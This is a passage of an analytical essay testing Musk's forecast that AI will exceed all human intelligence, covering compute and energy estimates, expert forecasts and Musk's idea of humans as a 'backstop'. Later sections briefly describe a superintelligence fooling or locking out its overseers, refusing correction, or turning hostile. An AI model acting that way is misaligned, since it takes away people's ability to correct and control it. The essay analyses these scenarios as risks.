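With the older, faster growth rate, the middle row gives a date almost exactly matching Musk's "2030 or 2031". The newer rate gives a date a year and a half later. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of ten thousand, but this moves the date by only eight to ten years because steady doubling soon makes up the difference. Epoch AI rates chips by their 8-bit operations. An H100 performs about twice as many of these as of the operations counted here, so using them would make every date earlier by one doubling time.

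The human share would fall below 1% once machines exceeded 99 times humanity's total, which would take another 6.6 doublings. On the middle estimate, that would happen in late 2034 at the faster rate and in 2037 at the slower one.

### What the extrapolation would cost

These dates depend on the doubling continuing for years, which looks hard to afford. At the $25,000 apiece that Epoch AI assumes, 8.2 billion H100s would cost $205 trillion. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so after five more years of improvement the same computing power might cost $55 trillion. Reaching parity by 2031 would therefore take chips worth about half of the world's current annual output. The industry now spends close to $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of that output. Epoch AI thinks that the leading companies can grow faster than the industry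 for a few years by taking a larger share of existing chips, but that after this they could sustain their pace only if economic growth accelerated dramatically.

Electricity is an even harder limit, and Musk called it the limiting factor at Davos, according to Business Today (2026). An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 8.2 billion of them would need 5.7 terawatts, well above the roughly 3.5 terawatts that the world's power stations generate on average. More efficient chips would need less. Musk proposes putting AI on solar-powered satellites, and on *Moonshots* he saw a path to launching 100 gigawatts of them a year. At that rate, reaching 5.7 terawatts would take 57 years. He also thought launches from Earth could probably reach a terawatt a year, which would cut that to about six years.

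Measuring intelligence in watts, as Musk's remark about currency suggests, gives a very different date. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so all human brains together use about 164 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* says that the chips it tracked drew over 10 gigawatts when their total computing power passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that whole data centres typically use about twice as much power as their chips. At 20 gigawatts, machines are only about three doublings behind humanity, compared with nearly nine when measured in operations. But this measure can't be right, because it implies that a company makes its AI less intelligent by switching to more efficient chips.

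### Computing power is not competence

If the middle estimate of the brain's computing power is correct, a single Nvidia H100 chip, released in 2022, has as much computing power as a person. The models that ran on it in 2022 couldn't do a person's job. Today's models are far more capable on the same chip because researchers have found better ways to train and use them. The same hardware can therefore support very different levels of ability.

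Even the useful work that machines get from their chips doesn't grow in proportion to the number of operations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the year to November 2026, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. A forecast based on operations would have missed more than half of the growth in agent capacity.

Much of the stock also does work that people wouldn't normally call thinking. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers totaling about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, less than a third of the chips sold. Many of the other chips run older or smaller models, or choose which posts and advertisements people see on sites like Instagram. Counting only the five developers' chips delays parity by about a year, using the middle estimate and the faster rate.

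The human side of the comparison needs a similar discount, though, because the 8.2 billion people include babies, and everyone sleeps. Someone with a 40-hour job works less than a quarter of the 168 hours in a week, while a chip can run for all of them. Four times as much working time amounts to two doublings, which could easily cancel the correction for idle or misused chips.

### How minds combine

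Adding up intelligence makes sense only for some kinds of work. A hundred people searching a forest for a lost child cover about a hundred times as much ground as one, but if none of them can follow a proof in number theory, they don't understand it any better together. For work like understanding a proof, the ability of the best person matters much more than the total.

Musk himself relied on this distinction in the July interview when he argued that people would not stay in charge of a vastly more intelligent AI, just as chimpanzees would not stay in charge of people. If intelligence added up, a large enough troop of chimpanzees could design a rocket. The comparison undermines the calculation based on numbers of brains and chips, but not his conclusion, because an AI far enough above the best human thinkers might outperform all of humanity at some kinds of work long before the world had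 8.2 billion H100s.

What humanity can do also depends on how people organize, not just on the sum of their individual abilities. No single person knows how to make an advanced chip from sand. Thousands of specialists each know part of the process, and companies, universities, contracts and scientific journals connect what they know. Without these institutions, the same 8.2 billion people would have just as much computing power in their heads but couldn't make even a pencil sharpener. But people also use much of their intelligence to defeat each other, in lawsuits and wars for example, so humanity achieves less than it could if everyone cooperated.

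Copies of an AI model combine less well than different people do, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies of a model that is also right 60% of the time all give the same answer, their majority vote is still right only 60% of the time.

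Real models fall somewhere in between, since the same model can answer differently on a second attempt. In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt and others only sometimes. More copies would help with the tasks it sometimes completed, if someone could recognise the successful attempt. Similarly, Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors, all played by one model, was only slightly more accurate than the model alone. Companies can mix models from different developers for more variety, but those models have learned from much the same text.

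Machines still have large advantages. Training a single surgeon takes more than a decade, while a company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its chips allow and can improve them all at once. The copies can work much faster than people and pass on their complete notes when they hand off a task. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" depends on all these advantages, and if he is right, machines could outproduce humanity with far less computing power than all human brains combined.

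Speed helps less when the work has to wait for the outside world. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, and six of those go to clinical trials, development would still take six years even if the thinking were instant. Flawless coordination is also an assumption, since giving a million copies the same notes doesn't ensure that they divide the work sensibly or that any of them notices an error in the notes.

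### What exceeding humanity could mean

Musk could be roughly right about the date if he means only raw computation and if enough money and electricity are available. It could happen as early as 2027 on the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power. But passing that mark wouldn't by itself change what AI can do, just as matching one brain's computing power didn't give the H100 human abilities.

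He could also mean that machines will produce more useful intellectual work than people do. This is easier to observe, especially in mathematics, where AI is unusually strong. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. The true figures could be higher, since some authors may not mention their use of AI. People still did most of the work, but acknowledged use rose sixfold in four months, so this could change quickly.

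The volume of work AI produces can overstate how much it can do without people. OpenAI's agents already put in more workdays than its researchers do, but people still set the direction and often have to step in. Machines could therefore do most of the world's intellectual work by volume and still depend on people for the decisions that make it useful.

The strongest version of the claim is that AI could outperform all of humanity acting together. Musk came close to this in July, when he said there "really won't be anything" AI can't do better. He presented that as a consequence of AI exceeding the sum of human intelligence. To outperform humanity, AI would have to replace what scientists, companies and governments achieve through their institutions, including the experiments and construction that turn ideas into results. Having more total computation than humanity, or even more output, wouldn't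 show that it could.

The comparison also depends on whether the humans may use AI. Humanity without computers would be much easier to surpass than humanity with every AI system except the one being tested. By 2031 only the second will exist, so a single AI system would have to outperform billions of people and all other AI systems combined.

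## What forecasters say, and how earlier predictions turned out

Musk's dates are one person's guesses. Other forecasters have assigned probabilities to similar events, mostly with definitions fixed in advance. Their dates range from 2027 to the end of the century.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the latest round of the AI Impacts survey, covered only people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about one in ten replied, according to Portfolio. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers also date from December 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026 came out.

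The Forecasting Research Institute ran a newer survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry answered a question about AGI, as did a group of superforecasters.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI loosely, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. More than half of the respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, yet nearly half said it already existed or would within two years.

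The most recent forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes a mathematical model and its members' own probabilities. It gives dates for two kinds of system. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would rather keep, even if it had to dismiss all its human researchers, than employ the best researchers in the world without AI. The second is a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

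| Who answered | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
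| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AGI, loosely defined | 22% say it exists, another 24% expect it within two years |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

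Prediction markets fall in between. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the markets' central estimates in the 2030s as of early 2026. Metaculus users have generally expected a system to pass the four easier tests several years before one passes the harder set with the model car.

The panel's 2050 is easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on AGI before 2100. The year assumes that this happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about

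$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4.$$

The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would reach 62.5% halfway between those years, in about 2057. This is only approximate, because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it is further from Musk's forecast than the headline year is.

The question also concerns what the panellists will agree on, which may differ from what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to correct this kind of confusion, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who is almost certain that progress will be slow may still expect 30% of a panel to say in 2030 that it was rapid, because she thinks those colleagues will misjudge it. Her 30% is therefore not the probability she gives to rapid progress.

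### How much depends on the question

The AI Impacts survey's dates for tasks and for occupations are 56 years apart, more than twice the 23 years between the AI Futures Project's 2027 and the panel's 2050. The survey's two targets are nearly the same, so at least one of its dates must be badly wrong. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asked whether respondents to the previous round really expected people to have AI that was better at everything and then hold back from using it for generations, even though it could do AI research better and more cheaply than they could. It is more likely that few respondents compared their answers to the two questions.

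Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asks some participants for the year by which a milestone has, say, a 50% chance of being reached, and others for the chance that it will be reached by a given year. Those asked the second question consistently give later forecasts.

For these reasons, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against quoting a single median year. Instead, it pools the 2023 round's answers about tasks and occupations, and reports a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range reflects the group's beliefs better than a single year does, though it averages the task and occupation answers, which contradict each other for reasons nobody has explained.

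*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round of the survey, which AI Impacts helped to run in 2016. Researchers expected AI to outperform people at driving a truck by 2027, at retail work by 2031 and at surgery by 2053. Asked about all occupations, the median respondent gave a 50% chance within 100 years. The survey has no comparable date for lawyers or for physicians in general.

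Forecasts about single tasks give the earliest dates. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well AI did over 6,000 kinds of text-based task. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Success here means "minimally sufficient quality", a much lower standard than surpassing a professional.

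The AI Futures Project expects a harder milestone than the panel does, and expects it much sooner. Its milestone is AI that beats the top experts at virtually everything, while the panel's is AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks. The two groups therefore disagree about the speed of progress even more than their dates suggest. Part of the disagreement arises because the panel answered months before METR's report on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project also sets aside the possibility that governments or companies slow progress.

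### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project's method is simple enough to reproduce. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. They began with the factor *u* by which AI already speeds programmers up, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every *T* months. If *U* is the speed-up at which the automated coder arrives, the wait is

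$$t = T\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right).$$

Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a speed-up of 2 now and 20 on arrival, with a doubling time of five months. These imply arrival in about 21 months, in May 2028.

The predicted date is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. It moves earlier, to November 2027, with the doubling time of 3.5 months that the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff. It moves later, to May 2029, if AI now makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, which is the top of the range in a METR study that METR itself considered biased downward.

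METR's report on Anthropic then changed the group's minds. Eli Lifland and colleagues used its estimates to calculate that AI assistance was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. Lifland's median forecast for when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi.

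In the November update, simple extrapolations of the new figures gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model gave a median of February 2027, counting only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on the same METR report, Anthropic's data and its employees' accounts of their own productivity. METR's estimate varies widely with the choice of benchmarks and models, as described earlier. Zvi takes the report seriously but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks people who changed their forecasts sharply in November should have done so months earlier, because the AI companies had been describing the same acceleration all along.

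### Predictions of success that expired

Confident predictions of this kind are almost as old as the field. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known one in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Musk made predictions in a New York Times interview in July 2020 and on X in April 2024. Dario Amodei made one at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in March 2025.

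| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | At the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be capable of "doing any work a man can do" | 1985 | A few programs, such as INTERNIST-1, did well at narrow expert tasks |
| Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | July 2025 | Grok 4, from Musk's own company xAI, completed about half of software tasks that take a person 110 minutes |
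| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human", probably | around the end of 2025 | The best agent in the Remote Labor Index did acceptable work on 2.5% of freelance projects |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Probably true of some teams at AI companies, but not of programming in general |

Simon also predicted in 1957, with his colleague Allen Newell, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That came true after 40 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Simon's broader prediction still hasn't come true, more than 40 years after its deadline.

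In January 2026 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, in effect conceding that his 2024 prediction of the same milestone had failed. Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* quotes Musk's exact words from 2024, which also help clarify what he meant by AI exceeding all humans within five years. He was talking about "the total amount of sort of sentient compute of AI", so he meant a combined total. Marcus asked what sentient compute was, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it.

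Amodei's case is less clear because he didn't say whose code he meant. In spring 2025, the heads of Google and Microsoft said AI was writing roughly 30% of new code at their companies, so a jump to 90% of all code by September would have been very surprising. That October, Amodei said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He had also said AI might be writing essentially all code within a year, but in 2026 he was still claiming only "most of the code" at major AI companies. His predictions were too early and too broad, but he foresaw a very large change that most programmers did not expect.

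Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed differently. The software improved much as he expected, but the jobs remained. Of these forecasters, only Simon and Hinton made claims about people's work specific enough to check without having to define "smarter."

### The bets

Gary Marcus responded to Musk's April 2024 prediction by offering to bet him $1 million that it would fail. Damion Hankejh, an investor who heads ingk.com, raised the offer to $10 million.

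A few days later Marcus proposed terms. He took Musk to mean that by the end of 2025 AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. He and Hankejh would win if they found just one piece of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI couldn't. He listed 11 things that ordinary people do, such as following the plot of a new film, making breakfast in a strange kitchen and learning a new video game within hours. He added three that only exceptional people manage, including discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

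The terms strongly favoured Marcus. Seven of his 11 everyday examples involve driving, cycling, housework or caring for someone, which go beyond intellectual work on most readings. One person can also be smarter than another without being better at everything. Even with a fairer list, Marcus would very probably have won. One item was writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and courts were still finding invented cases throughout 2026.

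Musk didn't reply, and neither did his representatives when the Wall Street Journal asked them about the bet. On a prediction market that one of Marcus's readers set up, 93% expected Musk to decline. He doesn't appear to have accepted later.

Marcus did find someone to take a different bet. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, accepted the ten challenges that Marcus set at the end of 2024. If AI has met fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage will give $20,000 to charity, and otherwise Marcus will give $2,000. On money alone, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks AI has a better than 91% chance of success:

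$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000+2{,}000} \approx 0.91.$$

He may have had other reasons to accept, such as wanting a public test. But the terms are much better evidence of what each side believes than a refusal would be, since a billionaire can decline a bet because he expects to lose or because he can't be bothered.

### Predictions that were too slow

Forecasters have also greatly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about a long list of possible events, including AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

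The institute's current panel made a similar mistake. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then an hour and a half. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months, METR's long-run rate. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview (Naam's figure is about four hours), so most of the growth the experts expected over eight months had already happened.

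Their longer forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so the two answers imply a doubling time of at least two and a half years from 2027 onward. At one doubling every seven months, a model would reach eight hours by about September 2027. The superforecasters said 2028. Some panellists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as the cost of computing power, but their forecasts would require a sharp one.

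AI researchers have also been slow to revise their forecasts. They expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If researchers expected their next forecast to be earlier, they should already have moved the current one. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that the group reacts too little to new evidence, though three is a small sample, and the largest revision came in the year after ChatGPT's release, which surprised almost everyone. The 2016 respondents also expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but chatbots could do that by about 2023.

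Individual sceptics have also made predictions that turned out wrong. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. LeCun's broader view that language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world may still be right, but he had chosen this example himself as something that no amount of scaling could fix.

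The same person can err in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonably good arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, perhaps fast enough for AI to manage eight-hour software tasks half the time by August, but progress was slower than that. He estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress on METR's tasks had been only about 50% faster than its historical rate. For 2026, he expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, but METR's estimates for Anthropic were well above that, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

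These misses give some reason to think that the panel's median of 2050 is too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) noted that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting. But most of the clear misses concern benchmarks and contests, and occupations have often been slow to change after AI achieved good scores. The panel could therefore have underestimated progress on benchmarks and contests and still be right about occupations.

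Other forecasters, like the panel, thought a very large acceleration unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that the progress of 2018 to 2024 would soon be repeated in two years, three times as fast. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR's estimate of roughly double speed at one company makes these forecasts look low, but it doesn't show that they are, because a threefold pace would have to last for two years.

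### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has publicly checked its own detailed predictions, which few forecasters do. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month in *AI 2027* how AI might come to automate its own development. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true because a forecast can peak in one year and still have more than half of its probability in later years.

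In August 2026 the group estimated that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, events that take nine months in the scenario take a year in reality. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the scenario's early 2026 section, on the automation of coding, "very on-point". The largest error was about public opinion, since the survey the group used showed no rise in attention to AI. As far as the group could tell, China had not merged its AI projects either. The leading American companies were also less secure than the scenario had assumed.

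The forecasters graded themselves, and the grades depend on which predictions one counts and how one averages them. The group dropped some older predictions from the August evaluation, and it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up programmers when the scenario began. Even so, 70% to 90% is a remarkably good result for a story that many readers took for science fiction. By November, based on METR's estimate of the speed-up from AI, reality was five months ahead of the scenario on that measure.

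By the end of 2025, the group had moved its forecast dates later than those in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Scoring a forecast

A probability with a date can be scored. The usual method is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If *p* is the probability that a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

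$$B = (p-o)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose two people forecast that AI will outperform every lawyer at legal research by a given date, one with 90% confidence and the other with 10%. If it doesn't happen, the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.01. If it does, the scores are reversed. Someone who says 50% gets 0.25 either way. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores a very poor 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84.

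The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the true chance is *q*, her expected score for announcing *p* is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. She can't improve it by exaggerating for attention or by hedging.

Musk's claim that AI will "soon" beat doctors and lawyers can't be scored, because it has neither a probability nor a deadline. His April 2024 prediction is easier to score, but "probably" might mean anything from 55% to 95%, which would give him a score between 0.30 and 0.90. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a 35% to 65% chance that all white-collar work will be automated before 2028 will score between 0.12 and 0.42, whatever happens. That forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so scoring it will also require deciding whether pauses like OpenAI's count as one.

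Someone who keeps predicting that a one-time event won't happen yet will have an excellent record until it does, and even then a low average Brier score, which normally indicates accuracy, can hide the miss. Suppose that for five years running, two people forecast whether AI will surpass lawyers by the end of the year, and it does so in the fifth. An enthusiast who says 80% every year averages 0.52. A sceptic who says 5% every year averages 0.18, even though he was almost certain it wouldn't happen in the year it did. Someone who says 20% every year averages 0.16, slightly better than the sceptic.

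### What a poor record is worth

Failed predictions mainly show how much to trust a forecaster's confidence. They don't make the opposite of the next prediction more likely. Suppose the other evidence gives a 10% chance that AI will be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Suppose also that Musk would predict this 95% of the time if it were going to happen, and 90% of the time if it weren't, because he nearly always predicts something of the kind. After hearing him, the probability should be

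$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 0.105.$$

If a forecaster would make a prediction 50% of the time when it is true and only 5% of the time when it is false, hearing that prediction should raise a 10% probability to about 53%. Musk's record is a good reason to assume that his prediction hardly changes the 10%, and to look directly at the measurements, but it is not a reason to go below 10%.

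The AI Futures Project has published probabilities, revised them in both directions and admitted its mistakes, so its November forecast should count for more than Musk's, even though the dates are similar. But the group changed its mind mostly because of METR's report, so anyone who has already taken that report into account shouldn't count the same evidence twice.

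## What a biological backstop would be

The forecasts concern when machines will overtake people, but don't address what people would be for afterwards. Musk has changed his mind about this repeatedly for more than a decade. On 3 August 2014 he wrote on Twitter, now X, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was "increasingly probable". The same month he recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* recounts.

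A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts. It prepares the machine, loads the operating system and then stops. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains that the computer doesn't necessarily delete the program, but the program's work is over. If people are a bootloader for superintelligence, their part in history ends once they have built it.

Musk was more hopeful in May 2024. According to Nordot, he answered an audience question at the Milken Institute's annual conference by saying that biological intelligence could serve "as a backstop, as a buffer of intelligence". In his November post, he repeated the idea and added the remarks about brittleness and will. Then on 2 April 2025 he returned to the older comparison, writing that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence".

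On 1 December 2026 the journalist Liel Leibovitz asked Musk about the bootloader in the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast from the magazine Tablet. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, has the fullest version of his answer. Musk expected digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but he didn't think people should give way to it. He argued that people have proved resilient on Earth, while nobody can yet be sure how robust digital intelligence is, so people should remain as its last safety net, even if technology makes them much smarter than they are now.

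News reports described this answer differently. In IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), people step in if digital systems prove vulnerable. In IThome's summary, they are the last line of defence if a superintelligence misjudges something or runs out of control. In Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026), they guard against a potentially hostile superintelligence. Huxiu's translation of the answer mentions only robustness, which fits a breakdown better than a rebellion. But Musk may have had both in mind, since elsewhere in the interview he said the chance of a superintelligence destroying all or most of humanity "is not zero", according to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция*.

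The bootloader and the backstop are also more compatible than they look. A bootloader normally stays on the disk and runs every time the computer restarts. Without one, a running computer keeps working, but it can't restart after a crash. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence might crash therefore has a practical reason to keep humans as its bootloader.

### Three jobs

In baseball, the backstop is the fence behind the catcher that stops the balls he misses and does nothing for most of the game. Musk's statements are compatible with at least three jobs for people, only two of which are similar to a backstop in this sense.

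As a reserve, human intelligence would take over if the machines stopped working. People would feed themselves, restore power and eventually restart the computers, or at least sustain a civilisation that could build new ones. To do this, they would have to survive whatever stopped the machines, know how to work without them, and have supplies such as seed, tools, fuel and spare parts. They would need little authority over the machines, which would no longer be running, but they would need physical access to places such as power stations.

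As a safeguard, people correct or resist a machine that is still running and has made an error or turned hostile. To notice that something is wrong, they need enough skill to tell a bad decision from a good one that they don't understand. However well fed and equipped they are, they also need a way to stop the machine. Either the machine and its operators must accept human authority, or people must have access to a switch that the machine can't block.

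When people serve as a source of will, they decide what is worth doing and machines do it. This role takes little technical skill and almost no equipment beyond a way to instruct the machines. Authority matters most, because people's decisions have no effect unless the machines act on them.

A reserve is useful only when the machines are down, while a safeguard or a source of will is useful only when the machines are running. Preparing people for one role can make them worse at another. For example, people who left all the work to machines and only told the machines what to do could be an adequate source of will for generations, but they would become a poor reserve.

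Musk's argument for the backstop is that people are tough. A reserve doesn't have to be tougher than the thing it replaces, though, as long as it fails at different times. If machines fail in a given century with probability *m*, and *r* is the chance that people can take over given that the machines have failed, the chance of losing both is

$$m(1-r).$$

Suppose machines fail in 2% of centuries. If people fail in 10% of centuries, independently of the machines, both fail in 0.2%. If people fail in only 1% of centuries, but only when the machines do, both fail in 1%. People fail a tenth as often in the second case, yet both fail together five times as often. Musk compares how often people and silicon each fail, but the value of a reserve depends on *r*.

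### Archives, overseers, implants and Mars

Several of Musk's other proposals also protect something against disaster and are easy to confuse with the backstop. In the Tablet interview he suggested storing human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He gave the example of Rome, which could build great aqueducts. According to iFeng's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), he said Europe then lost the knowledge and took about 500 years to overtake Roman technology. He has already sent up a sample, a copy of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* on glass, in the Tesla Roadster that SpaceX launched into orbit around the Sun.

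An archive like this is a data backup. It preserves information, but the information is useful only if someone finds it, understands it and has the tools to apply it. Asimov's plot illustrates much the same point. A mathematician sends scholars to the edge of the galaxy on the pretext of writing an encyclopedia that will shorten a coming dark age, but his real plan depends on having trained people settled there.

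Human oversight is routine work, like that of the Penda Health clinicians who worked with AI Consult. A safeguard of last resort is similar, but it has to work after ordinary oversight has failed, perhaps because the machine has fooled the overseers or locked them out. Oversight also doesn't provide a reserve. A law firm whose partners check every page the software drafts may still be unable to file anything when the software is down.

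Musk has also proposed merging people with machines through brain implants, which his company Neuralink makes. He told Axios in 2018 that the long-term aim was "to achieve a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". The purpose is to keep people from falling behind. If it worked, it might also make them better safeguards, since they could follow more of what a superintelligence was doing. But it would make them a weaker reserve, because an event that disabled the machines would also impair the people who relied on them to think.

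A settlement on Mars would be a backup of humanity in case of a disaster on one planet, whereas the reserve is humanity as a backup for machines. Musk once hoped that a settlement would protect against every kind of catastrophe. According to Arena Magazine, he told Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind, in 2012 that people on Mars could carry on if something destroyed civilisation on Earth. Hassabis replied that a superintelligent AI with the goal of destroying humanity could follow them there, for example through their communication systems or on their rockets. Musk had not thought of this and was speechless.

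Hassabis's objection applies to any refuge that relies on distance. A Mars settlement would still help against an asteroid, but an intelligent opponent could choose to target it. Mars also doesn't suit Musk's December argument, which was about people's resilience on Earth. Settlers on Mars would depend on machines for air, and if machines stopped working, the settlers would die long before anyone on Earth ran out of food.

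### Four cases

The differences between the three jobs are clearest in particular disasters.

| Case | Reserve | Safeguard | Source of will |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solar storm destroys power grids | Works, if people can feed themselves until the power returns | Has nothing to correct | Has no machines to direct |
| A pandemic spares the machines | Weakened, and can't restart machines that stopped for lack of staff | Works, if enough qualified people survive | Works, if anyone survives whom the machines obey |
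| A superintelligence runs its own robots and power plants | Works only if it breaks down and people have kept land, tools and skills | Fails, unless the machine accepts correction | Works only if the machine adopts human aims |
| People have forgotten how to make chips | Can keep farms going, but can't replace computers | Works, if people can still spot errors and stop the machine | Works until the chips wear out |

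A solar storm is the strongest case for a human reserve. A severe storm drives electric currents through long power lines, and these currents can wreck the large transformers the grid depends on, but they don't directly harm people on the ground. Most of the computers in data centres would probably survive too, but they would stop once the emergency generators ran out of fuel. People would therefore have to repair the grid. This is much easier than rebuilding computing from nothing, although the water pumps and food deliveries people rely on also need electricity.

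The surviving humans would also have to want the machines back. A town could repair its waterworks and leave the data centre switched off, especially if residents had disliked what went on there. The human reserve can therefore save civilisation without saving machine intelligence, and Musk's phrase "a backstop for intelligence" doesn't distinguish between the two.

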